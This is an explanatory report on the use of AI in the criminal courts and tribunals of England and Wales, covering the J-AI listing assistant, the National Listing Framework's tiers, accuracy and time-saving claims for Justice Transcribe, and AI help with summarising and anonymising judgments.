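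Even the choice of tier can be a matter of judgement. In the pub case, the evidence depends on what two passers-by remember, which is enough for Tier 2 under the guidance for judges. But under the Practice Direction, Tier 3 is for cases that need ordinary witnesses and where delay would do less harm. One judge could reasonably give the man a fixed date in Tier 2 and another a flexible date in Tier 3. Tier 2 could also become very full, because many of the violent and sexual cases that make up so much of the backlog depend on witnesses' memories. If most of them go into Tier 2, the tier will be little help in deciding which to hear first.

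Software built on these rules, including the J-AI assistant, could check that a proposed date fits the custody time limit, the judge's authorisation and everyone's availability. It could also flag cases whose circumstances have changed. But it can't calculate the correct order of trials, because the rules don't define one. Developers could train a model to predict judges' tier decisions, but it would learn their inconsistencies. Its training data might also lack the reasons for those decisions, since the Judiciary of England and Wales recommends noting the main factors behind a tier but does not require it in every case.

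Past data on trial lengths has a similar weakness, because estimates must now include the time a jury needs to reach a verdict. Wood Green's 2024 estimates left this time out, as did those in a practice protocol from Greater Manchester Crown Courts (2026). A tool that compared old and new estimates without adjusting for the difference could wrongly show that trials were getting longer.

The Practice Direction prepares for digital tools in one way, by letting the Senior Presiding Judge order lawyers to supply listing information as structured data, in a set form and by a set time. But Lady Justice Yip, who holds that post, wrote in the Judiciary of England and Wales' *A new approach to criminal listing* (2026) that the framework does not reduce judges' decisions to an "automated process".

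Leaving out the weights is defensible, because a judge can consider differences between people that a points system would miss. But without weights, nobody can easily check whether two courts give similar cases the same priority, which was much of the reason for national rules.

### Reactions and early effects

New Law Journal's *New national approach to listing set for October* (2026) reports that Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, said the framework would prioritise rape cases, which is only partly right. Sexual offences will normally go into Tier 2 and get a fixed date, but so will any ordinary trial expected to last more than five days. Judges can't put a case in Tier 1 just because it involves a sexual offence or has traumatised the complainant.

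In its *CBA Response to Sir Brian Leveson’s Review (Part 2)* (2026), the Criminal Bar Association said it expected to support most or all of Leveson's efficiency proposals, though it wanted careful thought about the use of AI. The new rules give barristers little of what they wanted on availability. Their availability is only a secondary factor, and a barrister's absence will not normally justify moving a trial if someone suitable can take over without unfairness. This protects trial dates, but it depends on finding a replacement from a shrinking pool of criminal barristers.

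Lawyers at Pump Court, a barristers' chambers, pointed out that holding a defendant in custody counts towards a case's priority but does not by itself put the case in a particular tier or guarantee a fixed date. The man in the pub case could therefore be in prison awaiting trial and still have only a flexible date.

The framework will take time to change what happens in court. Existing trial dates stand unless there is a proper reason to reconsider them, and older cases get a tier only when they next come before a judge. Each of the 77 Crown Court centres must also write a plan for how it will divide its capacity and which kind of flexible date it will use. Drafts are due by April 2027, and the courts must publish the final versions by July. The first quarterly court statistics to cover the new rules will be for October to December 2026, which the Ministry of Justice normally publishes in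 late March.

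## What is the AI listing assistant meant to do, and what has its pilot shown?

J-AI is software that gives judges and listing officers information to help them schedule cases. In his February speech, Lammy gave it three tasks: flagging cases that need action, estimating how long each case will take, and finding room for more cases. HMCTS has been testing it at Preston and Isleworth Crown Courts since early 2026 but does not appear to have published any results, so the argument for J-AI still depends on what better information could do for a court's schedule.

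### Three different tasks

Flagging stalled cases is the easiest task to automate. The average Crown Court centre has more than 1,000 open cases, and one can stall without anyone noticing, perhaps because the prosecution hasn't sent some phone records or nobody has booked an interpreter. A program would need only simple rules to compare each case with its timetable and list those that have missed a deadline, provided staff record each step when it happens. A more ambitious version would learn from past cases which problems usually stop a trial.

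To predict how long a trial will last, developers would normally train a model on completed trials, using facts the court knew in advance, such as the charge and the numbers of defendants and witnesses. For the wounding outside the pub, the model might show that half of similar trials finished within three days but one in five took at least five (these figures are invented). Such a range is more useful than an average because the court could avoid booking a vulnerable witness's trial straight after one that might overrun.

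Listing officers can't change an estimate that a judge has confirmed, so the best time for a prediction would be before the plea and trial preparation hearing, where the judge can compare it with the lawyers' own estimate.

If a defendant pleads guilty on the morning of a three-day trial, a courtroom becomes free for three days. The software would look for another case that fits the gap, the judge's authorisation and everyone's availability. An experienced listing officer can do this for one building, but the number of possible matches grows quickly across a region. It may grow further because courts can now transfer cases digitally to judges anywhere in the country, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Technology to bolster justice for victims as government responds to Leveson* (2026). Searching through the matches is routine for a computer, but getting the data is harder because barristers'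 clerks keep the barristers' diaries and the police know their officers' shifts.

The list of tasks had changed slightly by June, when the Ministry of Justice's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* promised a new AI tool, apparently J-AI, to help judges list trials. Solicitor News' *AI legal assistants to be developed to tackle Crown Court delays* reported that judges planned to use it to identify cases ready for trial and to group similar hearings. Identifying ready cases needs much the same checks as flagging stuck ones, but grouping is a new task and would help judges set up blitz courts.

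### What J-AI is built on

J-AI builds on technology that the NHS uses to speed up processes and cut waiting times, Computer Weekly reported. Sackman, the courts minister, had tried the tool by late February and called it "seriously exciting". Canadian Lawyer's *UK's new judicial national listing framework to utilize artificial intelligence* quotes her as saying that it uses technology and thinking now commonplace in the health service. Lammy was vaguer in his statement to MPs and spoke only of learning from the NHS. J-AI could therefore be an adapted NHS product or a new program based on an NHS idea.

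Neither Lammy's written statement nor Sackman's answers to MPs about the pilot identify the NHS system. They also leave out who built J-AI, what kind of model it uses and which records it relies on. These details matter because different designs fail in different ways. A statistical model that uses a few standard facts about each case will miss anything outside those facts, such as a witness who is about to move abroad. A language model that reads the case papers might find the witness's plans, but it could also misread the papers. HMCTS (2026) lists "explainable" and "transparent" among its principles for responsible AI, and naming the type of model and its data would be an easy way to follow them.

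The courts could reasonably look to hospitals for ideas, though hospital methods for predicting how long a booking will last may transfer more easily than methods for predicting whether it will go ahead. Both operating theatres and courtrooms are expensive rooms that need several specialists at once for a length of time that nobody knows exactly. But a defendant may gain from delay, while a patient usually wants the operation to happen. Trials also often collapse on the first morning because of a guilty plea, and operations have no close equivalent.

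Leveson also supports using AI for listing, and recommendations 94 and 95 of his review deal with technology for scheduling. In the review's overview, he called for AI tools to help judges with listing, along with live data dashboards and scheduling tools inside Common Platform, the digital case system the criminal courts already use. His proposals are broader than J-AI, since a dashboard showing which courtrooms are free tomorrow would be useful without AI.

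### What better predictions could gain

The clearest potential benefit is in overbooking, because courts often don't know which trials will fall through. The following example uses invented numbers and assumes that one trial's chance of falling through doesn't affect another's.

Suppose two trials share a courtroom and each has a 60 per cent chance of going ahead. Both will fall through 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4), leaving the room empty. Both will be ready 36 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and one set of witnesses will have to go home.

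Suppose the 60 per cent figure is an average, with half the trials having a 90 per cent chance of going ahead and the other half a 30 per cent chance. If staff can't tell them apart, they will sometimes pair two firm trials and sometimes two doubtful ones, and over many pairs the results will still average 16 and 36 per cent. A tool that could tell them apart would let the court put one of each in every room.

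| How the court pairs trials | Room empty | One trial ready | Both trials ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without knowing which are firm | 16% | 48% | 36% |
| Two firm trials (90% each) | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| Two doubtful trials (30% each) | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| One firm and one doubtful | 7% | 66% | 27% |
| One of each, using a tool that is right 80% of the time | 13% | 54% | 33% |

With perfect sorting, the room is empty only 7 per cent of the time and double-booked 27 per cent. Across 100 courtrooms, the court would hear 93 trials instead of 84 and send home 27 sets of witnesses instead of 36, without booking any more trials. Booking more trials could not achieve both improvements on its own.

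The benefit shrinks quickly as the tool makes more mistakes, and a tool that guessed at random would bring none. If the tool puts a case in the right group four times out of five, the trials it labels firm have a 78 per cent chance of going ahead, and those it labels doubtful have a 42 per cent chance. The courtroom is then empty about 13 per cent of the time, so the court gets only about a third of the benefit of perfect sorting.

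Real courts would probably gain less than the example suggests, because listing officers and judges already know something about which trials may not go ahead. The assistant should therefore be compared with an experienced officer's judgement, not with random pairing. Trials also last several days, and a courtroom that is empty on Monday morning may be in use by the afternoon.

### An earlier scheduling project

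HMCTS has tried to modernise listing before. Its Scheduling and Listing Project aimed to give managers a better picture of capacity across all HMCTS buildings and the public more certain hearing dates. HMCTS began a pilot in January 2021 at Oxford County Court, which hears civil claims, and judges there also remained in charge of listing.

The project did not give the Crown Court the modern system that Lammy wanted. In 2025, the Ministry of Justice published a notice, *HM Courts & Tribunals Service Scheduling & Listing System*, to inform technology suppliers about possible work on such a system. In February 2026, five years after the Oxford pilot began, Lammy said local listing was still done with pen and paper.

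Any national system for the Crown Court would have faced at least two obstacles in those years. Each court had its own listing practices, so developers would have had to adapt the software to dozens of local methods or persuade judges to give them up. The criminal justice agencies also had ageing IT systems that exchanged data poorly, according to Leveson, and a scheduling program is of limited use if staff must retype information from the police and prosecutors.

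J-AI has better prospects on the first point, because courts now share the National Listing Framework's terms and timetable. It is also a smaller project, since it advises the people who do the listing and need not replace every system they use. Poor data remains a problem. If a court has kept its listing decisions on paper, developers will have little to train a model on, and nobody can check the model's predictions against that court's past decisions.

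### The pilots and their evaluation

Preston and Isleworth are reasonable places to start. Preston is in Lancashire and Isleworth is in west London, so HMCTS can see whether the tool works in different parts of the country. Isleworth had also shown interest in new ways to list trials, with its 2019 plan to drop warned lists.

Sackman told MPs how HMCTS would evaluate the pilot in a written answer on 9 March, *HM Courts and Tribunals Service* (2026). The criteria include expected effects on:

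- the administrative effort that listing takes
- the timeliness and consistency of listing
- the accuracy of listing and the amount of work that staff have to redo
- the effective use of court capacity

HMCTS will also ask staff and judges how easy the tool is to use and how much confidence they have in it.

These are sensible things to measure, but the answer gave no targets, so HMCTS could count almost any saving in staff time as a success. The criteria also omit some of the results that matter most to the public, such as how long people wait, how many trials are ineffective, and whether some groups of defendants or victims wait longer than others. Confidence is a weak test because users can be confident in a tool that is wrong.

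Academics made a similar point in their *Consultation response to Sir Brian Leveson's Independent Review*. They identified organising caseloads as one of three main uses for AI in the criminal courts, but warned that the benefits might not appear if speed became the key measure. For example, a court could list cases faster by accepting the software's first suggestion every time, and only discover weeks later that it had to rebook the trials.

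Even a careful before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret. Ministers removed the cap on sitting days for 2026/27, planned blitz courts in London from April, and backed listing rules that changed nationally in October. If Isleworth used its courtrooms better in late 2026 than in 2025, any of these could be the reason. Two courts are also too few to average out local events such as one very long trial.

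HMCTS could get better evidence by first running J-AI without showing anyone its predictions. Staff would list trials as usual, and researchers would then check whether trials the tool gave a 90 per cent chance of going ahead did so about 90 per cent of the time. They could also compare its estimates of trial length with those of lawyers and judges. If the tool did better, HMCTS could use it in randomly chosen weeks and compare the results with those from the other weeks. This would take longer, but it would separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes.

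Lammy said a national roll-out would begin "as soon as possible" if the pilot succeeded, Computer Weekly reported. Sackman's answer was more cautious. She said the pilot's findings would inform any decision on wider use. If the government went ahead, it would design a further evaluation to its own research standards and would expect to publish it. She made no such commitment for the pilot itself, so the public might never see its results if it failed. In June the Law Society, which represents solicitors, called for a thorough evaluation of AI in the Crown Court and for the government to publish the results, according to the Law Society Gazette.

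The official documents since then suggest slow progress. In July, the Judiciary of England and Wales reported that judges were still working with HMCTS "to explore" how AI could help with listing decisions and were separately reviewing other digital listing tools. The judiciary's response to Leveson's recommendations covered only those within the Lady Chief Justice's responsibilities and included no reply to recommendations 94 or 95.

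The government responded to all 180 recommendations on 12 October and accepted the overwhelming majority, at least in principle. *Government to work with profession in reshaping criminal law market* (Hilborne, 2026) reports that the accepted uses of AI include processing police evidence, improving prosecutors' decisions, and translation and transcription in court. In its October press release, the ministry promoted video hearings for newly arrested defendants and up to £5 million for case co-ordinators, but did not mention recommendations 94 and 95, J-AI or any other AI for listing. If the ministry had good results from Preston and Isleworth, it would probably have included them in a press release about courtroom technology. Their absence is only weak evidence against the pilot, though, because the evaluation may have been unfinished.

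### How the tool could go wrong

Poor records are the most ordinary risk. A listing officer may know from a phone call that a key witness is wavering when the case file doesn't mention it. Old records can also mislead, since a model trained heavily on data from 2022, when barristers took industrial action, would predict too many failed trials. The Nuffield Foundation's *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026), a review of the evidence, described justice data as "poorly utilised" and suggested that better analysis could show where delay builds up. That analysis would be worth doing even if J-AI predicted badly, and it might reveal gaps in the records before anyone relied on them.

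Predictions can also make themselves come true. Suppose J-AI rates a trial as doubtful, so the court puts it second in line for a courtroom. The first trial goes ahead, and the second has to wait several more months. During the wait, a witness loses patience and withdraws, and the prosecution drops the case. The rating now looks correct in the records, and the next version of the model, trained on those records, rates similar cases as even more doubtful.

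The opposite can happen with flags. If J-AI warns that a case isn't ready and staff fix the problem, the trial goes ahead and the warning looks wrong. Counting only correct predictions would therefore score the harmful prediction above the helpful warning.

The effects may fall unevenly on different people. In the courtroom example, 30 doubtful trials in every 100 courtrooms turn out to be ready. If the court pairs trials at random and decides by chance which goes first, 9 of those 30 are sent away. If it uses a perfect tool and always puts the firm trial first, 27 of the 30 are sent away, even though the total number of trials sent away falls by a quarter.

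Some kinds of case would be overrepresented among those doubtful trials. For instance, some complainants in domestic abuse cases are under pressure to withdraw, and a model could learn to treat such cases as less likely to go ahead. Their trials would then wait longer, leaving more time for them to be pressured into withdrawing. Defendants could also wait longer if their cases resemble those that often end in late guilty pleas, even if they are innocent and ready for trial. Removing characteristics such as sex or ethnicity from the data might not solve this, because the type of charge or a person's home area can carry similar information.

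In the example, the room is empty 7 per cent of the time whichever trial goes first. A court could therefore avoid this harm by giving first place to whoever would suffer more from another delay, and still get the full benefit of better pairing. That choice would also fit the National Listing Framework's guiding principle. Developers could still accidentally undermine this approach if the software's list always started with the trial most likely to go ahead.

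### Is it enough that judges decide?

Ministers, judges and HMCTS have all responded to these worries by saying that J-AI only assists and people make the decisions. A working group of judges and criminal justice agencies agreed in 2026 that AI must assist human decision-making, not replace it. In another answer on 9 March, Sackman said the pilots had human oversight and any expansion would include ways to identify, challenge and correct errors.

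The reply is good as far as the final decision goes. A judge can reject a date that would be unfair to a child witness, even if J-AI recommends it, and the government can't use the software to push its preferred prosecutions to the front. Both sides can also ask a judge to reconsider a date. None of this would be true of a system that set trial dates automatically.

Leaving the final decision to a judge gives less protection at the earlier stages. If listing officers rely on J-AI to find the options they put to a judge, it will influence the decision before the judge sees anything. A judge who gets three possible dates may have no reason to ask about a fourth that the software missed. Omissions are also harder to notice, because a stalled case without a flag looks like any other, whereas someone will probably spot a flag on a case that is running smoothly.

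People under time pressure are more likely to defer to J-AI. The Law Society Gazette reported in February that the Lady Chief Justice hopes changes to listing will free judges from some of the administration it involves. That is a reasonable aim, but J-AI saves time only if people don't recheck everything it produces. The more often it is right, the less carefully they are likely to check, and the easier it becomes to miss its errors.

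As safeguards, J-AI could show the reasons for each prediction and how uncertain it is, and HMCTS could record how often staff and judges overrule it and what happens afterwards. If they almost never overruled it, the tool might be excellent or they might have stopped checking, and only comparing its predictions with the actual outcomes would show which. Listing officers would also need the training and standing to disagree with it. Leveson recommended reviewing their grades and improving their training, and an officer who understands why a trial is likely to overrun is much better able to question a prediction that it won't.

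## How accurate is AI transcription, and what will the courts use it for?

Justice Transcribe is the Ministry of Justice's in-house AI tool for recording, transcribing and summarising speech. More than 12,000 probation officers, who supervise offenders in the community, use it to write up their meetings. Immigration judges use a courts version to take notes of hearings, and the courts service, HMCTS, is studying whether the tool could produce official transcripts of Crown Court cases. The ministry regularly publishes how many meetings the tool has summarised, but it has not published an error rate.

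### From speech to a written note

A probation officer records a meeting with an offender. Speech recognition software transcribes the recording, and a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, condenses the transcript into a structured note. The officer must then check and correct the draft.

Speech recognition can get a word wrong, and a language model summarising even a perfect transcript can leave out something important or add something nobody said. The officer who was at the meeting can catch both kinds of mistake, but only by reading the draft carefully while they still remember the meeting clearly.

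That may be hard on a busy day. In *Speech AI*, the Ministry of Justice's account of the early pilot, one officer describes having ten appointments in a day and, for the first time, finishing every note before going home at 8pm. This saved the officer from spending the next morning catching up, but it also meant checking the last of ten AI drafts at the end of a very long day.

### Where the ten minutes comes from

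The ministry first gave the tool to 1,000 officers in October 2025, the Law Society Gazette reported. In his February speech, Lammy called the results "transformational" and said the tool had saved more than 25,000 hours across 150,000 meetings.

Nobody had measured those hours. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026), published on the day of the speech, explains that probation officials suggested a saving of ten minutes per meeting as "a broad operational assumption". The ministry multiplied that saving by the number of meetings and warned that the result was "an illustrative estimate only". Lammy left out the warning. The ministry used the same assumption in its June and August updates.

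| Period from 7 October 2025 to | Meetings summarised | Hours saved, at an assumed ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February 2026 | 150,000 | 25,000 |
| 2 June 2026 | 800,000 | 133,333 |
| 29 July 2026 | 1,200,000 | 200,000 |
| 14 September 2026 | 1,500,000 | 250,000 |

The September count comes from the Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*, and the hours beside it are based on the same assumed time saving per meeting. The hours in the table rise only because officers use the tool more. The ministry's method would produce the same totals whether each meeting actually saved two minutes or twenty.

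In June the ministry also forecast a saving of about 450,000 hours a year. Saving ten minutes per meeting, officers would need to use the tool in 2.7 million meetings a year to reach that total. This is plausible, since they used it for about 400,000 meetings between 2 June and 29 July, a rate of roughly 2.6 million a year. The saving would be about one working week a year for each of 12,000 officers. The Law Society Gazette reported that the ministry also described the saving as 18,750 "calendar days", which are days of 24 hours. That is equivalent to 60,000 working days of seven and a half hours.

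A saving of ten minutes a note may well be about right. The ministry reported that the early pilot cut note-taking time by 75 per cent, but did not explain how it measured this. A cut of that size would save ten minutes on a note that used to take a little over 13. By June, officers had submitted 63,000 ratings through the app, averaging 4.7 out of 5, but the ministry cautioned that these were voluntary and might not represent all users.

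The National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement*, a case study from October 2026, presents the tool as a practical example for other public bodies. Scottish Legal News reported that staff said they spent less time on notes, kept better records and engaged better with the people they supervised. The tool probably saves some time, but staff impressions can't show how much. The ministry could find out by timing a sample of officers with and without the tool, including time spent checking drafts.

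Even a measured saving might not help the probation service get more done. The National Audit Office warned in a May guide that faster individual tasks do not automatically produce savings across an organisation, according to Digital Watch's *UK NAO guide sets AI oversight questions for public bodies*.

### How to count errors

The usual measure of a transcript's accuracy is its word error rate. To calculate it, a tester compares the transcript with a careful human version and counts the wrong words (substitutions), missing words (deletions) and extra words (insertions).

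Word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken

Suppose a witness to the fight outside the pub says, "I did not see him hit the man", and the software produces "I did see them hit the old man". The software has deleted "not", substituted "them" for "him" and inserted "old". That is three errors in eight spoken words, an error rate of 37.5 per cent.

The measure gives every word equal weight. If the software had dropped only "not", the rate would be 12.5 per cent and the witness would appear to have seen the attack. The rate would be the same if it had only changed "the man" to "a man", an error that would not matter. The standard rate also does not count mistakes about who was speaking. A transcript could get every word of "You hit him first" right and still attribute a barrister's accusation to the witness.

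The average Crown Court sitting day has 3.3 hours of hearings, which at 150 words a minute produces about 30,000 words. Even a word error rate of 4 per cent would mean 1,200 errors a day, or about six a minute. Most would probably be harmless, but one missing "not" could matter more than all the other errors combined.

The companies that transcribe Crown Court hearings have a much stricter contractual target of 99.5 per cent accuracy, and the ministry wants "a similar level" from AI, according to *Law Reporting*, a written answer to an MP (Sackman, 2025). If the target means a word error rate of 0.5 per cent, a transcript of the same day could contain up to 150 errors.

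Error rates can also differ widely between speakers, which an average doesn't show. In an invented example, the judge and barristers speak 22,500 of the day's words, and the software gets 2 per cent of them wrong. The witnesses speak the other 7,500, in accents the software handles badly or too far from a microphone, and it gets 10 per cent wrong. The overall rate is still 4 per cent, but 750 of the 1,200 errors are in the witnesses' evidence. A court should therefore want separate error rates for witnesses, and for different accents, before it relies on the overall rate.

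### Noise, overlapping voices and legal language

In *Written evidence (POL0002)* to a House of Lords committee, Lauren Harrington, who researches speech and language at the University of York, says the main causes of transcription errors include background noise, people talking at once and speakers far from the microphone. When researchers tested commercial systems on a phone recording from a noisy pub, one system turned "onion bhaji" into "Nicki Minaj" and another "dragon curry" into "drug coverage". In a test on a video of a band rehearsal, the software transcribed musical instruments as speech and missed or garbled most of the actual words.

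A courtroom is usually much quieter than a pub, so these results are a poor guide to how often Justice Transcribe would fail there. They are also a poor guide to the newest software. Parker (2025) noted in *Transcribing trust* that recent AI models had made speech recognition far more accurate. Overlapping speech is still likely to be a problem in court, because people interrupt each other most when they disagree, and those exchanges are often the ones that matter later.

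Courtroom language also causes errors. Researchers at the University of Surrey found that off-the-shelf tools could turn "my lady", which barristers pronounce "mee-lady", into "melody", and the legal term "inherent vice" into "in your advice". They trained their own system on 139 hours of UK Supreme Court hearings and on legal documents, and it made up to 9 per cent fewer errors than leading commercial tools. If that is a relative reduction, a transcript with 1,200 errors would still have about 1,090. The Supreme Court is also an easier test than the Crown Court, because it hears legal argument from barristers but no witnesses.

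People make mistakes too. Harrington described a police transcript in which two people seemed to be discussing quantities of drugs. An independent expert found that they were talking about how much weight they could lift in the gym. When a recording is unclear, listeners rely on what they expect to hear, and the police expected to hear about drugs. Experts try to avoid this by starting without any information about the case, but a minute of indistinct audio can take them an hour or more.

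### Text that nobody spoke

Ellen Lefley, deputy legal director of the charity JUSTICE, warned that some AI transcription tools use a language model to fill gaps left by poor audio or long silences. This makes the transcript more likely to sound plausible but also more likely to contain invented text. Her warning, reported in Legal Futures' *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* (2026), was about tools that social workers use.

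Lefley cited a case from research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. An AI summary had wrongly recorded that someone expressed suicidal thoughts. In a family court, such an error could become evidence in deciding whether a child should go into care.

The institute's researchers interviewed 39 social workers from 17 councils. Many said the tools saved them time, but their views varied widely on accuracy and on who was responsible for checking (Eichler, 2026, *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*). The researchers called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*. The institute's Imogen Parker still argued in *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026) that the tools could give social workers considerably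 more time with people, provided somebody reviewed the output properly.

Interviews with 39 people can show that serious errors happen, but not how often. Word error rate isn't much help either, because an invented sentence of eight words would add less than 0.03 percentage points to the rate for a 30,000-word day. The measure doesn't apply to summaries, which are supposed to use different words, so testers would need to check each statement in a summary against the recording.

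That is possible only if the recording still exists. Lefley said some tools delete the audio within 30 days by default, so a parent who says "I didn't say that" may have no way to prove it. People could also falsely deny what they said, knowing that nobody can check. In criminal cases, the police and the Crown Prosecution Service already stress the importance of keeping the original audio. Keeping it creates privacy and storage problems, but it's the most useful safeguard available for any disputed record, and it works with any transcription software.

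### Judges' notes in the immigration tribunal

The Immigration and Asylum Chamber has gone further with transcription than any other part of the courts and tribunals. It hears appeals against Home Office decisions, such as refusals of asylum, and is separate from the criminal courts. Its judges sit without a jury and have to explain their decisions, so they need good notes of the evidence. The courts version of the tool transcribes a hearing as it happens and organises the text into case notes.

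HMCTS finished testing the technology there in early 2025. The Law Society Gazette reported that ministers first called the findings "encouraging". Ministers later said the findings showed "strong accuracy", though Sackman (2026) gave no figure in *Criminal Proceedings*. The tool was still being trialled in June 2026, according to Legal Futures' *AI legal assistants to help speed up work of Crown Court*. By the time the ministry published its one-year progress report on AI, it had introduced the tool throughout the chamber under the name Judicial Transcribe.

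The ministry says judges now prepare decisions faster. The Justice AI Unit's *Our Work* lists this among its "pilot signals", along with less manual note-taking and more time engaging with the people in the hearing, but gives no figures for any of them. The ministry rolled the tool out nationally before it had finished preparing the tool's entry under the government's transparency standard for algorithms. It would have been better to publish the entry first.

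Notes are a sensible place to start, because the judge has heard the evidence and can spot many of the mistakes. But asylum cases often depend on whether a person's account is consistent, so a wrong date in the notes could make a truthful person seem unreliable. A judge who has stopped taking notes by hand would have less to check the transcript against.

### The Crown Court accuracy test

An official transcript needs to be more reliable than a judge's private notes because people who weren't at the hearing will depend on it. In April 2026 the Ministry of Justice announced that HMCTS would study whether Justice Transcribe could meet the required standard for Crown Court hearings while cutting time and cost. Its press release, *AI court transcripts to boost access to justice for victims*, didn't give the number of hearings, the method or the accuracy the tool would have to reach. HMCTS does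 not appear to have published any results.

A convincing test would cover different courtrooms and kinds of hearing, compare the AI's output with careful human transcripts, and report errors in witnesses' evidence separately. It would also record how long each transcript took to correct. Checking a whole day's hearing against the audio takes at least 3.3 hours, however good the software is. Checking only the passages that the software marks as uncertain would be much quicker, but it could miss mistakes that read fluently, which are the most likely to mislead.

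Brett Dixon, vice-president of the Law Society, wanted the research to assess fairness and confidentiality as well as accuracy, and asked for courts to keep the audio, New Law Journal reported. In January, Sackman accepted that people would need to review AI transcripts. HMCTS would also have to define the transcripts' "evidential status", including whether they would count the same in an appeal as transcripts made by people. It had not yet set up a process for finding, challenging and correcting errors.

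The ministry may have to make some of these decisions soon. Its contracts with commercial transcription companies come up for renewal in 2027, according to the Law Society Gazette. Without reliable results from the test, the ministry will find it hard to know how much human transcription to buy.

### What victims pay for transcripts

A Crown Court transcript can cost a victim hundreds of pounds, sometimes thousands. From spring 2027, victims in Crown Court cases will be able to ask for a free transcript of the judge's sentencing remarks, in which the judge explains the sentence. The Victims' Commissioner supports wider access because transcripts help victims and families understand what happened and take it in at their own pace. Charlotte Schreurs, a survivor who founded the Open Justice For All campaign, welcomed the AI study.

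The new right covers only a small part of a case. It doesn't include the witnesses' evidence or the barristers' speeches, and if the jury acquits the defendant, there are no sentencing remarks to request. A victim who wants to understand an acquittal will still have to pay for a transcript. Cheaper transcription could change that, which is the strongest argument for using AI to transcribe hearings.

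Sentencing remarks should be the easiest part of a case to transcribe because one experienced speaker usually talks without interruption, so good results on them would not show that the tool could accurately transcribe a cross-examination. Some transcripts also need redaction, for example to protect a complainant's identity, and failing to remove a name could do more harm than many wrong words. The ministry must also decide who else can have free transcripts. The Law Society Gazette pointed out that AI developers would be interested in them.

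### Recording in the magistrates' courts

Magistrates' courts need recording equipment before AI can transcribe their hearings. Sackman (2025), in *Trials*, told MPs that the government would introduce the equipment, as Leveson had recommended. Lammy promised it for every magistrates' court and said it would put their decision-making "on record". Recordings would give a defendant or victim who thinks a hearing was unfair evidence beyond notes and memories, which matters more if these courts are to hear more serious cases.

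AI transcription could make a bigger difference in magistrates' courts than in the Crown Court, because magistrates' courts deal with so many more cases that paying people to transcribe even a small share of their hearings would be expensive. Distance from the microphone is a common cause of errors, so giving each speaker a good microphone might improve accuracy as much as buying better software.

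### Does transcription make cases shorter?

AI transcription mostly doesn't save court time, because a transcript that a victim receives after a trial can't shorten that trial. The ministry has not claimed otherwise. When an MP asked how much time AI transcription would save across the courts, Sackman replied in March that the ministry had published no estimate and that the "main driver" for transcribing hearings was to make justice more open.

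Live transcripts might save some time during a trial. Barristers often slow down their questions so that the judge can take notes, and lawyers sometimes disagree about what a witness said earlier. In September 2026, Judge Nicholas Rimmer let all six barristers in a case at Southwark Crown Court record the proceedings so that they could concentrate on the evidence instead of writing it down. He expected this to improve productivity and make their submissions about the evidence more accurate, according to Rose (2026), in *Judge allows counsel to record and transcribe proceedings*.

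Rimmer said he allowed it only because the Crown Court had no "reliable provision of instant daily transcripts", unlike courts in countries such as Australia. He called the decision "something of a leap into uncharted territory" and set conditions. The barristers could transcribe on their own devices or use one outside service whose security the court had considered. They could not share the recordings or let anyone use them to train AI, and had to delete them as soon as practicable after the trial.

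Transcription might also shorten the wait between conviction and sentence. The ministry is testing a tool that drafts notes from recorded interviews for pre-sentence reports, which help judges choose a sentence. The probation officer still has to check the notes, draw on other information and write the report. Faster notes will bring sentencing forward only if the report is causing the delay.

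## What would AI do with judgments and case papers?

The government wants AI to work on the courts' documents as well as transcribe speech. The document work covers four tasks, though news reports often call them all "summarising". Errors are much easier to catch in some of these tasks than in others.

| Task | What goes in | What comes out | Who can check it | What an error could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
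| Summarising a judgment | A finished judgment | A shorter, perhaps plainer version | The judge who gave it | Mislead a victim, reporter or party about the decision |
| Writing up a judge's reasons | Spoken or rough reasons | A formal text | The judge who gave them | Add a reason the judge never had |
| Anonymising | A judgment or other document | A copy without names, or suggested cuts | The judge or court staff | Identify someone the court meant to protect |
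| Summarising evidence | Witness statements and other papers | A short account of them | Someone who reads the originals | Change the decision |

Judges can check a summary of a judgment they wrote because they already know what it should say, but they can't check a summary of witness statements they haven't read.

### Judgments and reasons

In February, Lammy said the ministry was piloting AI in magistrates' courts with district judges and legal advisers, the lawyers who guide magistrates on the law. He said the AI would speed up cases by "transcribing material, and summarising their judgments". He did not name the courts, and the ministry does not appear to have published any results.

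Lammy's description doesn't make clear what the AI tool would do. Magistrates' courts usually give their decisions and brief reasons aloud, so there is often no written judgment to summarise. The tool may instead condense the spoken reasons into a written record. An error in that record would matter more than an error in a summary for a victim, because lawyers might rely on the record when considering an appeal.

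Exact reasons would matter even more under Leveson's proposals, which would limit appeals from magistrates' courts to points of law and require the Crown Court's permission. AI would transcribe the relevant parts of the planned court recordings, so lawyers could compare the written reasons with what the court said.

Lammy says some immigration judges also use their note-taking tool to help "write remarks". The Justice AI Unit's *Justice Transcribe in Courts* lists hearing documents among its outputs. Neither account explains how much of the final wording comes from the judge.

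Tidying a dictated decision is very different from writing reasons from a few notes. Suppose a judge says, "I don't believe the account of the arrest, because the dates don't work." A language model might add that the person's evidence was vague, because that wording is common in refusals. The judge might agree when reading the draft, but vagueness was not a reason for the decision.

Sir Colin Birss, the Chancellor of the High Court, uses AI to find inconsistencies in judgments he has already drafted. He does not always agree with its suggestions but has clarified some wording as a result, New Law Journal reported. A judge's clerk could do the same job, but AI takes seconds, Birss said in Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says*. He knew of no judge who used AI to write a whole judgment. His method is safer than asking AI for a first draft, because he works out his reasons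 before he uses the software.

### Removing names

The Ministry of Justice said in February that it would use AI to anonymise material "across the court system". It did not specify which documents or who would check them. Some judges already use AI for this, especially in family cases. In Legal Futures' *AI helping judges avoid jigsaw identification and inconsistencies*, Birss said that the tool suggests changes, which the judge can accept or ignore, and that the judge remains responsible for the final version.

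Finding names is easier than preventing "jigsaw identification", in which readers work out who someone is by combining harmless details. For example, a judgment might mention a nurse with twins who recently moved to a particular town. If 200 nurses live there, one in 50 has twins and a quarter of those moved recently, the description fits only one person. Birss said some judges had found that AI spotted such combinations, which are easy to miss when looking for names.

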